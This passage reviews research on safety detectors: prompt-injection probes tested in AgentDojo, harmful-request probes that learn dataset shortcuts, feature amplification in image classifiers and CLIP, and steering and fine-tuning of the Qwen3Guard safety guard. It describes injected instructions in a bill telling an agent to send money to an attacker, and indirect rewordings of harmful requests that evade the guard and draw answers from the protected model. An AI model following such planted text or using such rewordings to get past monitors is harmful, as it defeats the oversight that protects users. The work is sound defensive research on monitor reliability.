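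*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found this problem in probes for prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page, and a language-model agent that reads them may follow them instead of its user's request. Kale and Vishwanath ran six open models as agents about 23,000 times each in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking.

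Researchers usually train such probes only on attacked runs, using the moments just after the agent reads injected text as positives and the other moments as negatives. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.97–1.00. But Kale and Vishwanath got 0.91–0.98 from a classifier that used only four numbers describing the position in the conversation and three describing the length of the prompt and tool outputs, without the text or the activations. The position numbers alone gave 0.80–0.86.

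To find out what the probes responded to, the pair varied the text the agent read at the same point in a task. In one banking task, the agent opens a bill containing a formatted message, supposedly from the user, that asks it to send money to an attacker. The "clean twin" is the same point in a run without an injection. The look-alike keeps the formatting, but its message says only that a planning review has moved to Friday. Another harmless version contains a plain instruction to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. A plain-text attack makes the attacker's request without the formatting.

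At the default threshold of 0.5, the usual probes flagged a median 80% of clean twins, 98% of look-alikes and 90% of the harmless instructions in familiar applications. But they also responded to the injection, since they ranked attacks above clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87.

The pair then added matched negatives to the training data: the clean twin of each formatted attack, a look-alike, and every other moment from the clean runs. They also added plain-text attacks as positives, so that formatting alone couldn't predict the label. With the same classifier before and after, false alarms on clean twins fell from 41–80% to 4–27% across the six models, and on look-alikes from 92–98% to 3–16%. Those ranges are for new tasks in applications that were in the training data, while the medians below also include applications that were not.

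| Applications | Training data | AUROC, attack against clean twin | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Standard | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 97% |
| Seen | With matched negatives | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 96% |
| New | Standard | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 89% |
| New | With matched negatives | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the probe got better at telling attacks from harmless text. AUROC rose, and the probe still caught almost all plain-text attacks. In new applications, AUROC hardly changed, and the probe flagged fewer inputs of every kind, including attacks. Much of the improvement there therefore came from a general drop in scores, and raising the threshold could have had the same effect.

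With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the matched probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications. The same classifier without matched negatives caught 91%, but it flagged 44% of look-alikes, compared with 2% for the matched probe. In new applications, the matched probe caught 82% and the other classifier caught 69%.

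The pair also added each kind of data separately. Adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut them only to 45%. Adding look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged. The negatives therefore have to match the positives in the trait that causes the false alarms.

The correction was also partly specific to the format. When Kale and Vishwanath put "TODO:" or a fake system-message label before harmless notices, the matched probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. In its training data, those formats appeared only in attacks. All these results come from one simulated benchmark. Its attackers reuse the same bank account or email address within an application, so some detection in familiar applications may depend on those strings. Kale and Vishwanath didn't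 test attackers who adapt to the probe.

### Probes that fail on a new dataset

Matched negatives expose false alarms, but a detector that relies on a shortcut can also miss hazardous inputs that lack it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful requests from a second dataset. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same two datasets, but they flagged only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from two other datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench, depending on the model and the training data.

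One probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 16.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests and 20.8% of the harmless requests in Dolly, another instruction dataset, so at that threshold it did worse than guessing. Setting the threshold too high doesn't seem to explain the low recall, because that should also have made false alarms rare.

The group then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of them. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions to change their structure, the false alarm rate fell to 0–17%. The probes also responded to individual words, falsely flagging 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

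When asked directly whether a request was safe, three of the models classified 96.5–100% of Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench correctly. Laubrock found the reverse with German texts, where probes separated the classes but the models' answers did not. The models could evidently recognise the harm, but the probes had learned an easier cue from their training data. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn such cues. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they trained each probe on only one harmful and one harmless dataset, and Kale and Vishwanath removed much of a similar problem by changing only the training data.

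More varied training data reduce the problem but don't remove it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time for testing. Across four models, pooled AUROC was 8.0–16.5 points higher under ordinary cross-validation, which mixes examples from every dataset into both training and test data, than under this stricter test. A classifier also identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Among the autoencoder features that mattered most to the probes, 28–44% were shortcuts that depended on the dataset. Amplifying one of these top features would therefore have a substantial chance of amplifying a sign of where the text came from.

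### Checking a direction before amplifying it

The operator can start by writing harmless counterparts to the hazardous examples, matched in format, length, vocabulary and bluntness. Some should go into training and others, with different content, into the test set. The counterparts should cover every format in which the hazard appears, because Kale and Vishwanath's probe reacted to "TODO:". A difference of means should use only these counterparts as negatives. In the earlier two-feature example, a pool of half ordinary inputs and half look-alikes gives the direction (1, 1.5), which still contains the format. A trained probe handles a mixed pool better, because the format varies among the negatives and so predicts the label poorly.

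For the next check, the operator leaves out one whole source of data at a time, such as a dataset, an application or a group of authors. They find the direction and set the threshold without that source, then measure recall and false alarms on it. The sources left out should include harmless ones, since a new kind of harmless text can raise the false alarm rate by itself. If all the hazardous examples come from one source, the operator can't tell whether the direction tracks the hazard or the source. After steering, the operator runs the look-alikes and the left-out source through the detector again to see whether amplification has made the results on either worse.

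Finally, the operator should train a simple classifier on the text alone, and another on facts such as length and position. If they do as well as the probe, the test gives no evidence that reading activations helps. Wang and colleagues found that classifiers using simple word counts were usually over 95% accurate on their original datasets. They took this as a sign that the probes also relied on surface patterns, though two classifiers can do equally well for different reasons.

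In Kale and Vishwanath's experiments, whether their text-only filter or the probe did better depended on the test. The filter, trained with matched negatives, was better at separating formatted attacks from clean twins in new applications, with an AUROC of 0.99 against the probe's 0.92. On plain-text attacks, the filter's AUROC was 0.78 and the probe's was 0.85. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, the filter caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the probe caught 82%.

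## Amplifying features in image classifiers

The most direct measurements of how amplification affects a detector come from image classifiers, where researchers varied the gain and recorded hits (recall) and false alarms at each setting. Most of these researchers were modelling human attention rather than building safety tools, and their targets were ordinary things such as cats and spaniels.

### Origins in models of attention

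When a monkey attends to motion in one direction, neurons tuned to that direction respond about 7% more strongly, and neurons tuned to other directions respond more weakly. In the feature similarity gain model, attention scales each neuron's activity up or down by a factor that depends on how closely the neuron's tuning matches the attended feature.

Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*, tested whether such scaling is enough to improve recognition. They used VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 that newer models have long since overtaken. It has 13 convolutional layers, each of which applies a set of filters to the image. For each filter and each category of object, Lindsay and Miller computed a tuning value f, which is positive if the filter responds more to that category than to others and negative if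 it responds less. They then multiplied the filter's activity by

1 + βf

where β sets the overall strength. They also replaced the network's last layer with 20 yes-or-no classifiers, one per category, trained on ordinary photographs.

The test images were harder, with either two photographs overlaid or four arranged in a grid, and each classifier had to judge whether its category was present. Without amplification, the classifiers were right on 64.4% of the overlaid images and 55.6% of the grids, where guessing would give 50%. Amplification at the last convolutional layer raised these figures by 18.8 and 22.8 points. These gains are best cases, since the researchers used the strength that worked best for each category. At the later layers, performance peaked at a β of about 0.75, which changed activity by 28.5% on average.

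Lindsay and Miller also varied the threshold of the unamplified classifiers on the overlaid images, and amplification gave a better trade-off between hits and false alarms than changing the threshold did. The accuracy figures alone don't show that amplification improved the separation of positive from negative images, because lowering the threshold can also raise the accuracy of a classifier that gives too few positive results. At modest strengths, amplification added many hits and few false alarms for most categories. At higher strengths, it added so many false alarms that overall performance fell.

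A second task was to detect stripes of a given orientation in a given quarter of the image. The pair compared amplifying the filters for that orientation with amplifying all activity at that location. Both raised d′ and lowered the criterion, but amplifying the location raised d′ more, and amplifying the orientation lowered the criterion more. Amplifying an orientation is more like amplifying a hazard feature, because it shifts the response to every part of the image towards the target.

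The results also depended on how the pair chose the gains. A filter's tuning value correlated only loosely with its effect on the classifier, at about 0.2 in early layers and 0.5 in late ones. Some filters that were strongly tuned to a category even made the network less likely to predict that category. When the pair set the gains by each filter's effect on the classifier rather than its tuning, amplification worked better in the middle layers and equally well in the last ones. As with directions in language models, the features that respond most to a target aren't always the best ones to amplify.

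### Training the gains for one target

Luo and colleagues set the gains by training. They inserted a layer of 512 weights after the fourth of VGG-16's five convolutional blocks, one for each filter in that block's output. Each weight multiplies its filter's activity everywhere in the image. The weights can't be negative, and all start at 1, so the new layer initially changes nothing. They trained only these weights and froze the network's 138 million other parameters.

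The network still had to sort photographs into all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, but the training loss gave extra weight to one target class:

loss on a target image = t × CE

loss on any other image = (1 − t)/999 × CE

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. The group calls t the attention intensity. At t = 0.001 every class counts equally, and at 0.002 the target counts twice as much as any other class. At 0.5 it counts as much as the other 999 combined. At 0.999 almost all the loss comes from the target, and at 1 all of it does. The t = 0.001 setting is a useful control because it has the same extra layer and training but favors no class.

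The group trained a separate set of weights for each of 200 target classes at each of the five intensities, 1,000 sets in all. They then tested the network with each set on equal numbers of target and non-target images. When the network's top answer was the target class, they counted a hit if the image belonged to that class and a false alarm if it didn't.

The test images were standard ImageNet photographs, blends of two photographs in which each obscured the other, and natural adversarial images, which are unedited photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. In one example, a network confidently labelled a dragonfly as a banana.

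In all three tests, hits and false alarms rose with intensity, and the criterion fell steadily, so the network became increasingly biased towards the target. Sensitivity (d′) rose and then fell, peaking at t = 0.5. In every test, d′ was significantly higher at this intensity than at the next-best one, though the difference was less consistent across the 200 classes for natural adversarial images (t(199) = 4.4) than for standard photographs (t(199) = 10.2). The paper plots the hit and false-alarm rates but doesn't give their values in the text.

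The best intensity can depend on how the readout works. In an earlier version of the paper, Luo and colleagues counted the target as reported if it was among the network's top five answers. Under that rule, d′ on natural adversarial images peaked at an intensity of 0.999 instead of 0.5.

The group also compared the 512 gains with a common way of adapting a network, retraining its last layer, which adjusted 4,096,000 weights with the same loss at t = 0.5. On all three kinds of image, the gains produced a higher d′, with a larger increase in hits relative to false alarms.

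This is consistent with the earlier algebra, which shows that a re-fitted readout does at least as well as any gain if it has access to the activations being amplified. The last layer of VGG-16 receives those activations only after another convolutional block and further processing, by which point the network may have discarded useful differences. Luo and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Another possibility is that 4 million weights are too many to fit well with only about 1,200 training photographs of the target class. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

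### Why moderate intensity worked best

The training loss explains much of the pattern. At t = 1, the loss does not penalise labelling every image as the target, so training can keep any gain that raises the target's score, even if the score rises just as much on other images. At t = 0.001, a gain that helps the target is worth little if it makes the other 999 classes harder to recognise. At t = 0.5, false alarms raise the loss enough that training favours gains that raise the target's score mainly on target images.

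The weights also became more extreme as intensity rose, and more of them fell to zero. Switching off a filter helps the frozen layers that follow if the filter contributes only noise, but if it separates the target from something similar, those layers can't recover the lost information.

The invented numbers below show how d′ can improve while false alarms rise. The last two columns assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width and that 1 in 10,000 inputs is a target.

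| Amplification | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Recall with threshold reset to 0.1% false alarms | Precision without resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.1% | 3.6 | 70% | 6.5% |
| Moderate | 85% | 0.2% | 3.9 | 80% | 4.1% |
| Strong | 90% | 2% | 3.3 | 60% | 0.4% |

Moderate amplification doubles the false alarm rate, but the rate starts so low that the extra hits still raise d′, which means the detector is better at telling targets from other inputs. Because nearly all inputs are harmless, precision falls unless the operator also raises the threshold. Strong amplification catches the most targets at the original threshold, but the fewest when thresholds are adjusted to equalize false alarm rates.

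Luo and colleagues didn't reset the threshold in this way. They calculated d′ from one pair of rates at each intensity, so the improvement in recall at a fixed false alarm rate depends on the bell-curve assumption. Their base rate was also artificial, since half of the test images contained the target. The standard test photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 per class. With only about 50 non-target photographs in a test, a single false alarm produces a rate of 2%. Averages over 200 classes are more precise, but the test can't show whether a detector for any one class would reach the 0.01% false alarm rate that a rare hazard might require.

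The size of the benefit also depends on the target. In *The Perceptual Boost of Visual Attention Is Task-Dependent in Naturalistic Settings*, Bickford Smith, Luo and colleagues (2020) trained similar weights for each of 85 sets of ImageNet classes, using only images from that set. This is comparable to an intensity of 1, where nothing outside the target counts. For every set, accuracy rose on the classes inside it and fell on those outside. If VGG-16 originally misclassified 30% of a set's images, their fitted trend lines imply a gain of about 12 percentage points inside the set and a loss of about 13 outside.

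The gain was larger for difficult sets and fell by about 4 points with each doubling in set size. An operator might therefore see less benefit from one set of feature gains that covers many hazards than from one that targets a single hazard. The gain was also smaller when the classes within a set were similar. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that similar classes activate the same features, so reweighting those features does little to separate them. The same problem would arise with a hazard and its look-alikes.

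### Multiplying, adding and suppressing

In their main experiments, Lindsay and Miller multiplied the activity of filters, strengthening some and weakening others. They also tried adding to the activity instead of multiplying it, and strengthening filters without weakening any. They compared the resulting four methods over 280 combinations of category and layer. Multiplying activity to both strengthen and weaken filters generally worked best.

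This fits the earlier theory that adding a constant can improve separation only through the nonlinear layers that follow. Lindsay and Miller point out that changing the classifier's threshold amounts to adding a constant at the classifier layer. Changing the threshold gave a worse trade-off than amplifying the last convolutional layer.

Multiplying a unit's response helps only when there is a mismatch to correct. In *The functional role of cue-driven feature-based feedback in object recognition*, Thorat, van Gerven and Peelen (2019) trained a small network on images of clothing. They then trained a cue, such as "look for a shoe", to adjust the network's hidden units by both adding to their input and multiplying their response. Test images contained up to four items, some of them blurred. The researchers measured performance as hits minus false alarms and compared the cue with an uninformative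 one.

The cue added an average of 1.5 points across different numbers of items when the network had already been trained on crowded and blurred images, and 11.7 points when it had been trained only on single, sharp items. With the heaviest blur, the gains were 2.3 and 21.4 points. The cue therefore helped more when the network hadn't been prepared for the task. Setting the adjustments by tuning values, as Lindsay and Miller had first done, improved performance by at most 3 points over no cue. Because the group trained the additive and multiplicative parts together, the results don't show how much each contributed. Hits minus false alarms can also improve when only the threshold moves, so this measure is weaker evidence of better separation than d′ would be.

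Son and Mishra (2018), in *ExGate*, multiplied each hidden unit by a learned number between 0 and 1, which could suppress a unit but not amplify it. They trained one set of these numbers on vehicles and another on animals, using small greyscale photographs in ten classes. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.0%, and the share of answers in the right broad category (vehicle or animal) rose from 83.0% to 98.2%.

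But Son and Mishra used the true label of each test image to choose between the vehicle set and the animal set, which gave the network part of the answer. The original network put 17% of images in the wrong broad category. Restricting it to classes in the right category would match the whole improvement if its best guess were correct for 30% of those images. Random guessing among the four vehicle or six animal classes would get 17–25% of them right. A hazard detector can't select its gains this way, because that would require knowing in advance whether the input is hazardous.

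Attention to locations gives a similar result to attention to features. *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance* reports that a network improved when researchers changed how strongly its units responded, but not when they changed which parts of the image those units responded to.

### Amplifying sparse-autoencoder features

These attention studies needed labelled images to find the gains. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement by using a sparse autoencoder with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by choosing the class whose name is closest to the photograph in that space.

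The group trained the autoencoder on CLIP's activations for unlabelled images. For each new image, their method multiplies all the active features by the same factor g, which gives

h′ = h + λ(g − 1)(f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)

where λ sets how much of the change to apply. They then rescale h′ to the length of h. The sum in brackets is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h without its constant term b₀. If ε is the reconstruction error and s = λ(g − 1), the formula becomes

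h′ = h + s(h − b₀) + sε

The constant b₀ is close to the average activation, so uniform amplification moves each image further from the average image. This improved accuracy slightly in every test. For the larger of two CLIP models, the gains were 4.1 points on CIFAR-100 (everyday objects), 1.1 on CUB-200 (bird species) and 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Some of this improvement may be a change of bias. Dividing the last formula by 1 + s, which doesn't affect the direction of h′, gives

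h − (s/(1 + s))·b₀ + (s/(1 + s))·ε

Without the error term, this subtracts the same vector from every image. With a linear readout, that only adds a constant to each class's score, which is equivalent to changing the threshold for any single class. The comparisons in the paper's main text don't include such constants.

Chatzoudis and colleagues note that the largest gains were on classes that CLIP confuses with similar ones. For example, the smaller CLIP model had most often mistaken tractors for lawn mowers, and its accuracy on tractors rose from 55% to 80%. The group takes this as a sign that amplification brings out what is distinctive about an image. But a constant that favoured tractors over lawn mowers would also raise accuracy on tractors, while lowering it on lawn mowers, so this result isn't enough to confirm their interpretation.

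The group also tested selective amplification. For each image, they used a second vision model to retrieve the 50 most similar training images and divided these into two groups by label. They then steered the image towards the features of one group and away from those of the other. The labels were CLIP's own guesses in one version and the true labels in the other, which gives an upper limit rather than a usable method. The table shows accuracy for the larger CLIP model. It includes a comparison that used the difference between the two groups' average CLIP activations, without an autoencoder.

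| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 64.0% | 55.1% | 61.1% |
| Uniform amplification | 68.1% | 56.1% | 62.9% |
| Selective, guessed labels | 79.1% | 57.0% | 76.9% |
| Same labels, no autoencoder | 79.0% | 54.0% | 76.8% |
| Selective, true labels | 85.4% | 61.9% | 81.6% |
| Same labels, no autoencoder | 84.1% | 61.5% | 84.1% |

The largest gain with the autoencoder was 21.4 points, on CIFAR-100 with true labels. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder contains useful features, but that the ones most important for reconstructing an image aren't necessarily the ones that help classify it, which makes it difficult to choose which to amplify.

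The table also shows that steering without the autoencoder did almost as well, or better, on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so most of the selective gain there came from the retrieved images. Those images add information about the new image from a second model, and the true labels add still more. With guessed labels, the autoencoder's clearest advantage was on bird species, where steering without it lowered accuracy. All these figures are accuracies over a hundred or more classes, not false alarm rates for a single class.

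### Switching steering off when reconstruction fails

Uniform amplification can do harm if the autoencoder represents an image badly, because the term sε adds the reconstruction error to the activation. Chatzoudis and colleagues measure the problem with the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = ‖ε‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

where μ is the average activation. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and a value above 1 means that the autoencoder did worse than if it had returned the average every time. Their gate steers an image only if its FVU is below a set value. They chose this value without labels, from the FVUs of training images in CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

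The gate was tested using one autoencoder, which was trained on images from CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet together and also applied to other datasets. The table shows accuracy for the smaller CLIP model, with the gate set to pass 99% of the images used to calibrate it.

| Images | No steering | Steering, no gate | Steering with gate | Share steered with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 61.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 100% |
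| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8% | 48.8% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7.0% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 23.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 85.5% |

The gate prevented the large losses on aircraft, scenes and birds, almost entirely by not steering those images. It also removed most of the small gain on Caltech101. Including a kind of image in the training data doesn't ensure that the autoencoder reconstructs it well. The training data included bird photographs, but the autoencoder's average FVU on them was about 1.93.

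This gate could fail on rare hazards. An autoencoder may represent rare content poorly, and the gate would then switch amplification off for the inputs that steering was meant to help detect. The detector would perform no better on those inputs than it does without steering, though no worse. Anyone who adopts such a gate should therefore measure how often it allows steering on hazardous examples, as well as on inputs in general.

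### Weakening a misleading feature

Steering can also reduce false alarms by weakening a feature that misleads the detector. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which adding a word to an image makes the model classify the image by that word instead of by what it shows. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components, that is enough to produce these errors.

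Their method starts from pairs of clean and corrupted images. It replaces the signal along one connection at a time with the signal from the other image in the pair, and drops the connection from the circuit if the output barely changes. For each component that remains, the average difference between its normalised activations on attacked and clean images gives a direction v. The steering then removes part of that direction:

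h′ = h − α·max(c, 0)·v

where c = h·v/‖v‖² measures how far the activation lies along v. At α = 1 the intervention removes the whole component along v, and at 0.5 it removes half of it. If c is negative, nothing changes, so the formula acts on a part of the image only when the activation there points towards the attack.

Żukowska and colleagues report that deactivating specific circuits can defend CLIP against typographic attacks, in which words placed in an image mislead the model. In one example, switching off a circuit associated with violent content changes how CLIP interprets an image. Resisting these attacks is a different task from detecting weapons, but a similar intervention might reduce a weapon detector's false alarms on harmless images that contain danger words. The circuit may also respond to real weapons, however, in which case weakening it could cause the detector to miss them.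 Testing this would require running photographs of real weapons through the steered model and comparing its recall with the unsteered model's at the same false alarm rate.

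## Steering a language model that screens requests

A guard model has only the text of a request to judge what someone wants, so its verdict can depend on the wording. When Karne steered Qwen3Guard, the direction that raised recall to 100% mainly represented blunt wording, and harmless requests can also be blunt.

### A guard that responds to bluntness

Karne prepared each of 647 harmful requests in three wordings with the same intent, one indirect, one direct and one blunt. Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, the model that Qwen3Guard was meant to protect, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Qwen3Guard's score was the probability it gave to the verdict "unsafe". Karne set the alarm threshold so that 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, scored above it.

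| Wording | Requests Gemma answered | Requests Qwen3Guard flagged | AUROC against harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 of 647 | 40% | 0.85 |
| Direct | 71 of 647 | 89% | 0.99 |
| Blunt | 12 of 647 | 99% | 1.00 |

Among the indirect requests, the guard flagged 55% of those that Gemma, the protected model, refused, but only 26% of those that Gemma answered. The indirect requests could still draw harmful answers. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer, and for 86% of these, two graders both judged at least one answer harmful as a response to the original request.

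Bluntness is a false cue because it changes a monitor's verdict without changing the intent of the request. All seven monitors in Karne's main comparison, including probes on Gemma's activations, flagged more requests as the wording became blunter.

For the indirect requests, too, the AUROC is fairly high but recall at a 1% false alarm rate is low. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports the same pattern in a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, which had an AUROC of 0.94 and a recall of 30%.

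### Moving the activations towards blunt wording

Karne then tested whether changing the activations would have the same effect as changing the words. At eight of the guard's layers, he subtracted the activations for each indirect request from those for its blunt version and averaged the differences over half of the requests. Scaled to length 1, this average is the explicitness direction v. He then steered the guard on indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered, changing the activation at every token of the prompt to

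h′ = h + α·s·v

where s is the average length of the individual differences at that layer. A strength of α = 1 therefore moves an activation by one average step from indirect to blunt wording, while the text stays indirect. The table shows the share of requests flagged with this direction and with three controls.

| Strength α | Explicitness direction | Same, harm component removed | Direction from harmless text | Random direction |
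|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

With the explicitness vectors at full strength, the guard treated indirect requests much as it treats blunt ones, 99% of which it flags. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so a disturbance of that size isn't enough to make the guard flag more requests. At a strength of 2, random vectors began to damage the guard, and its flag rate fell to 7%.

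Random vectors can also degrade a model's outputs at strengths where the chosen vector works. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the mean-difference vector shifted a judge model's assessments, while random vectors degraded them. Outperforming a random vector therefore doesn't show that the chosen vector separates hazardous inputs from harmless ones.

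### Harm and bluntness in the guard's activations

The push may work by making indirect requests look more harmful. To test this, Karne computed a harm direction inside the guard from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then removed the component along that direction from the explicitness direction. The remaining push moved the guard's activation along the harm direction by at most 0.2 standard deviations. At a strength of 0.5, it still raised the flag rate to 57%, an increase about half as large as the original.

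Some information about harm may have survived the removal. Karne computed the harm direction at the last token of each prompt but applied the push at every token. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer found that a harm direction computed at the last token was about 73° away from one computed from each activation's highest value across the prompt, and that removing the first hardly affected detection with the second. Karne also warns that removing one direction can't rule out harm information elsewhere.

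The control with harmless text is stronger evidence that the guard responds to wording. Karne computed an explicitness direction from 450 harmless WildChat prompts, again in several wordings. Steering with this direction at a strength of 0.5 raised the flag rate on the harmful requests to 70%. It also raised the guard's harm reading by 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.4 for the direction computed from harmful requests. The guard's harm direction therefore partly tracks explicitness, so an operator who amplified it as a hazard feature would also amplify explicitness.

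The bluntness direction was computed without any information about hazards. It therefore needs no hazardous examples, which is useful when the hazard is rare, but steering along it can improve detection only if the guard's later layers respond differently to bluntness in hazardous and harmless requests.

### The missing false alarm rate

Steering applies the same push to every request, and that push largely represents wording. It should therefore raise the scores of harmless requests too, much as lowering the threshold would increase both correct and false alarms. Karne's main text and appendix on the steering method give flag rates only for harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show a net gain in detection.

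Karne also measured recall without steering as the threshold was lowered, using 105 of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Recall was 24% at a 1% false alarm rate, 45% at 2%, 62% at 5% and 68% at 10%. Lowering the threshold could therefore match the 57% recall from steering at a strength of 0.2, with a false alarm rate of roughly 4%. Steering at that strength would be better only if it caused fewer false alarms.

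At a strength of 0.5, the steered guard caught 91% of the requests, more than the unsteered guard caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. So even if steering made the guard flag one in ten harmless prompts, it would still have improved the guard's ability to tell hazardous requests from harmless ones, though that rate would be far too high for rare hazards. Resetting the steered guard's threshold on the 10,000 harmless prompts and measuring recall again would show whether steering also helps at a lower false-alarm rate.

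If steering had the same effect as rewording a prompt, it might add many correct detections and few false alarms. The unsteered guard flagged 1.4% of 2,000 other harmless prompts as originally worded and 0.6% when they were worded indirectly, a difference of less than one percentage point. On harmful requests, rewording changed the flag rate by tens of points.

However, the original prompts weren't all blunt, so the figures may understate how much bluntness matters. Steering every request would also push the already blunt ones a full step further, perhaps beyond anything in the guard's training data.

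Related experiments suggest that steering along a surface cue affects inputs that lack the cue. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) steered language models that grade answers from 1 to 10. These judges tend to give lower grades when, for example, a note claims that most earlier reviewers disliked the answer. Adding such a cue's activation direction lowered the grades of answers without the cue, and subtracting the direction from answers with the cue returned their grades close to the original level. Random directions of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect.

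Steering resembled a threshold change partly because Xu and colleagues limited how much it could reorder the answers. They measured grades rather than hazard detection, so their results don't give a false alarm rate for a model that screens requests.

Steering a chat model can similarly make it refuse more harmless requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a vector that pointed partly along the refusal direction made Qwen models refuse harmless prompts much more often.

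### Fine-tuning on matched wordings

Karne also tried to correct Qwen3Guard by changing its weights. He fine-tuned it on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. The versions differed in their training data, and he reset each one's threshold to flag 1% of the same 10,000 harmless prompts. The recall column covers the 105 test requests that Gemma answered in indirect wording. The "harm words" column uses XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words.

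| Training data | Recall | False alarms, indirect harmless prompts | False alarms, harm words | Average recall, 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
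| Same, plus harmless prompts with harm words and a penalty on changed scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests raised recall to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, because all the indirect text prepared for its training was labeled "unsafe". Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings cut those false alarms to 1.1% but lowered recall to 89%. Matched negatives improved probes for prompt injection on the same principle.

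The threshold was set on ordinary prompts. At that threshold, fine-tuning raised false alarms on XSTest prompts, which contain harm words but are harmless, from 0.4% to 9.4%. Comparing guards with similar false alarm rates helps test whether fine-tuning only made the guard more suspicious of alarming vocabulary. With a looser threshold, the original guard flagged 8.0% of the XSTest prompts and caught 62% of the harmful requests. The guard trained on both sides flagged 9.4% and caught 89%, so most of the improvement remains when false alarm rates are similar.

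Karne reduced the remaining false alarms by adding harmless prompts that contain harm words, again in several wordings, and by penalising the guard for changing its original scores on harmless prompts. This halved the false alarm rate on XSTest to 4.8% with almost no loss of recall on the main test. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary prompts, this version caught 60% of the indirect requests, whereas the original guard caught none. If 1 in 10,000 requests were hazardous, all of them indirect, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

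Adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones doesn't always have the same effect. Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. Average recall on the 24 other test sets fell from 55% to 44%, the original guard's level, and false alarms on XSTest fell by only about one percentage point. Many OR-Bench prompts are worded indirectly, so the guard probably learned to treat such wording as a sign of safety.

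The approach also worked on a second guard, Llama Guard 3, but caused more false alarms than on the first. Training on both sides raised recall from 5% to 90%, but it also raised false alarms on XSTest from 1.6% to 29.6%. The additional harmless prompts and the penalty lowered false alarms to 13.3%.

Fine-tuning taught the guard to give different verdicts on harmful and harmless requests in the same wording, which the explicitness vector alone had no information to distinguish. Steering also didn't save many labelled examples, since the explicitness direction came from half of the 647 requests, each in both wordings. But Karne didn't measure the steered guard at a matched false alarm rate, so fine-tuning isn't necessarily better than steering.

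### Steering a model that screens patient messages

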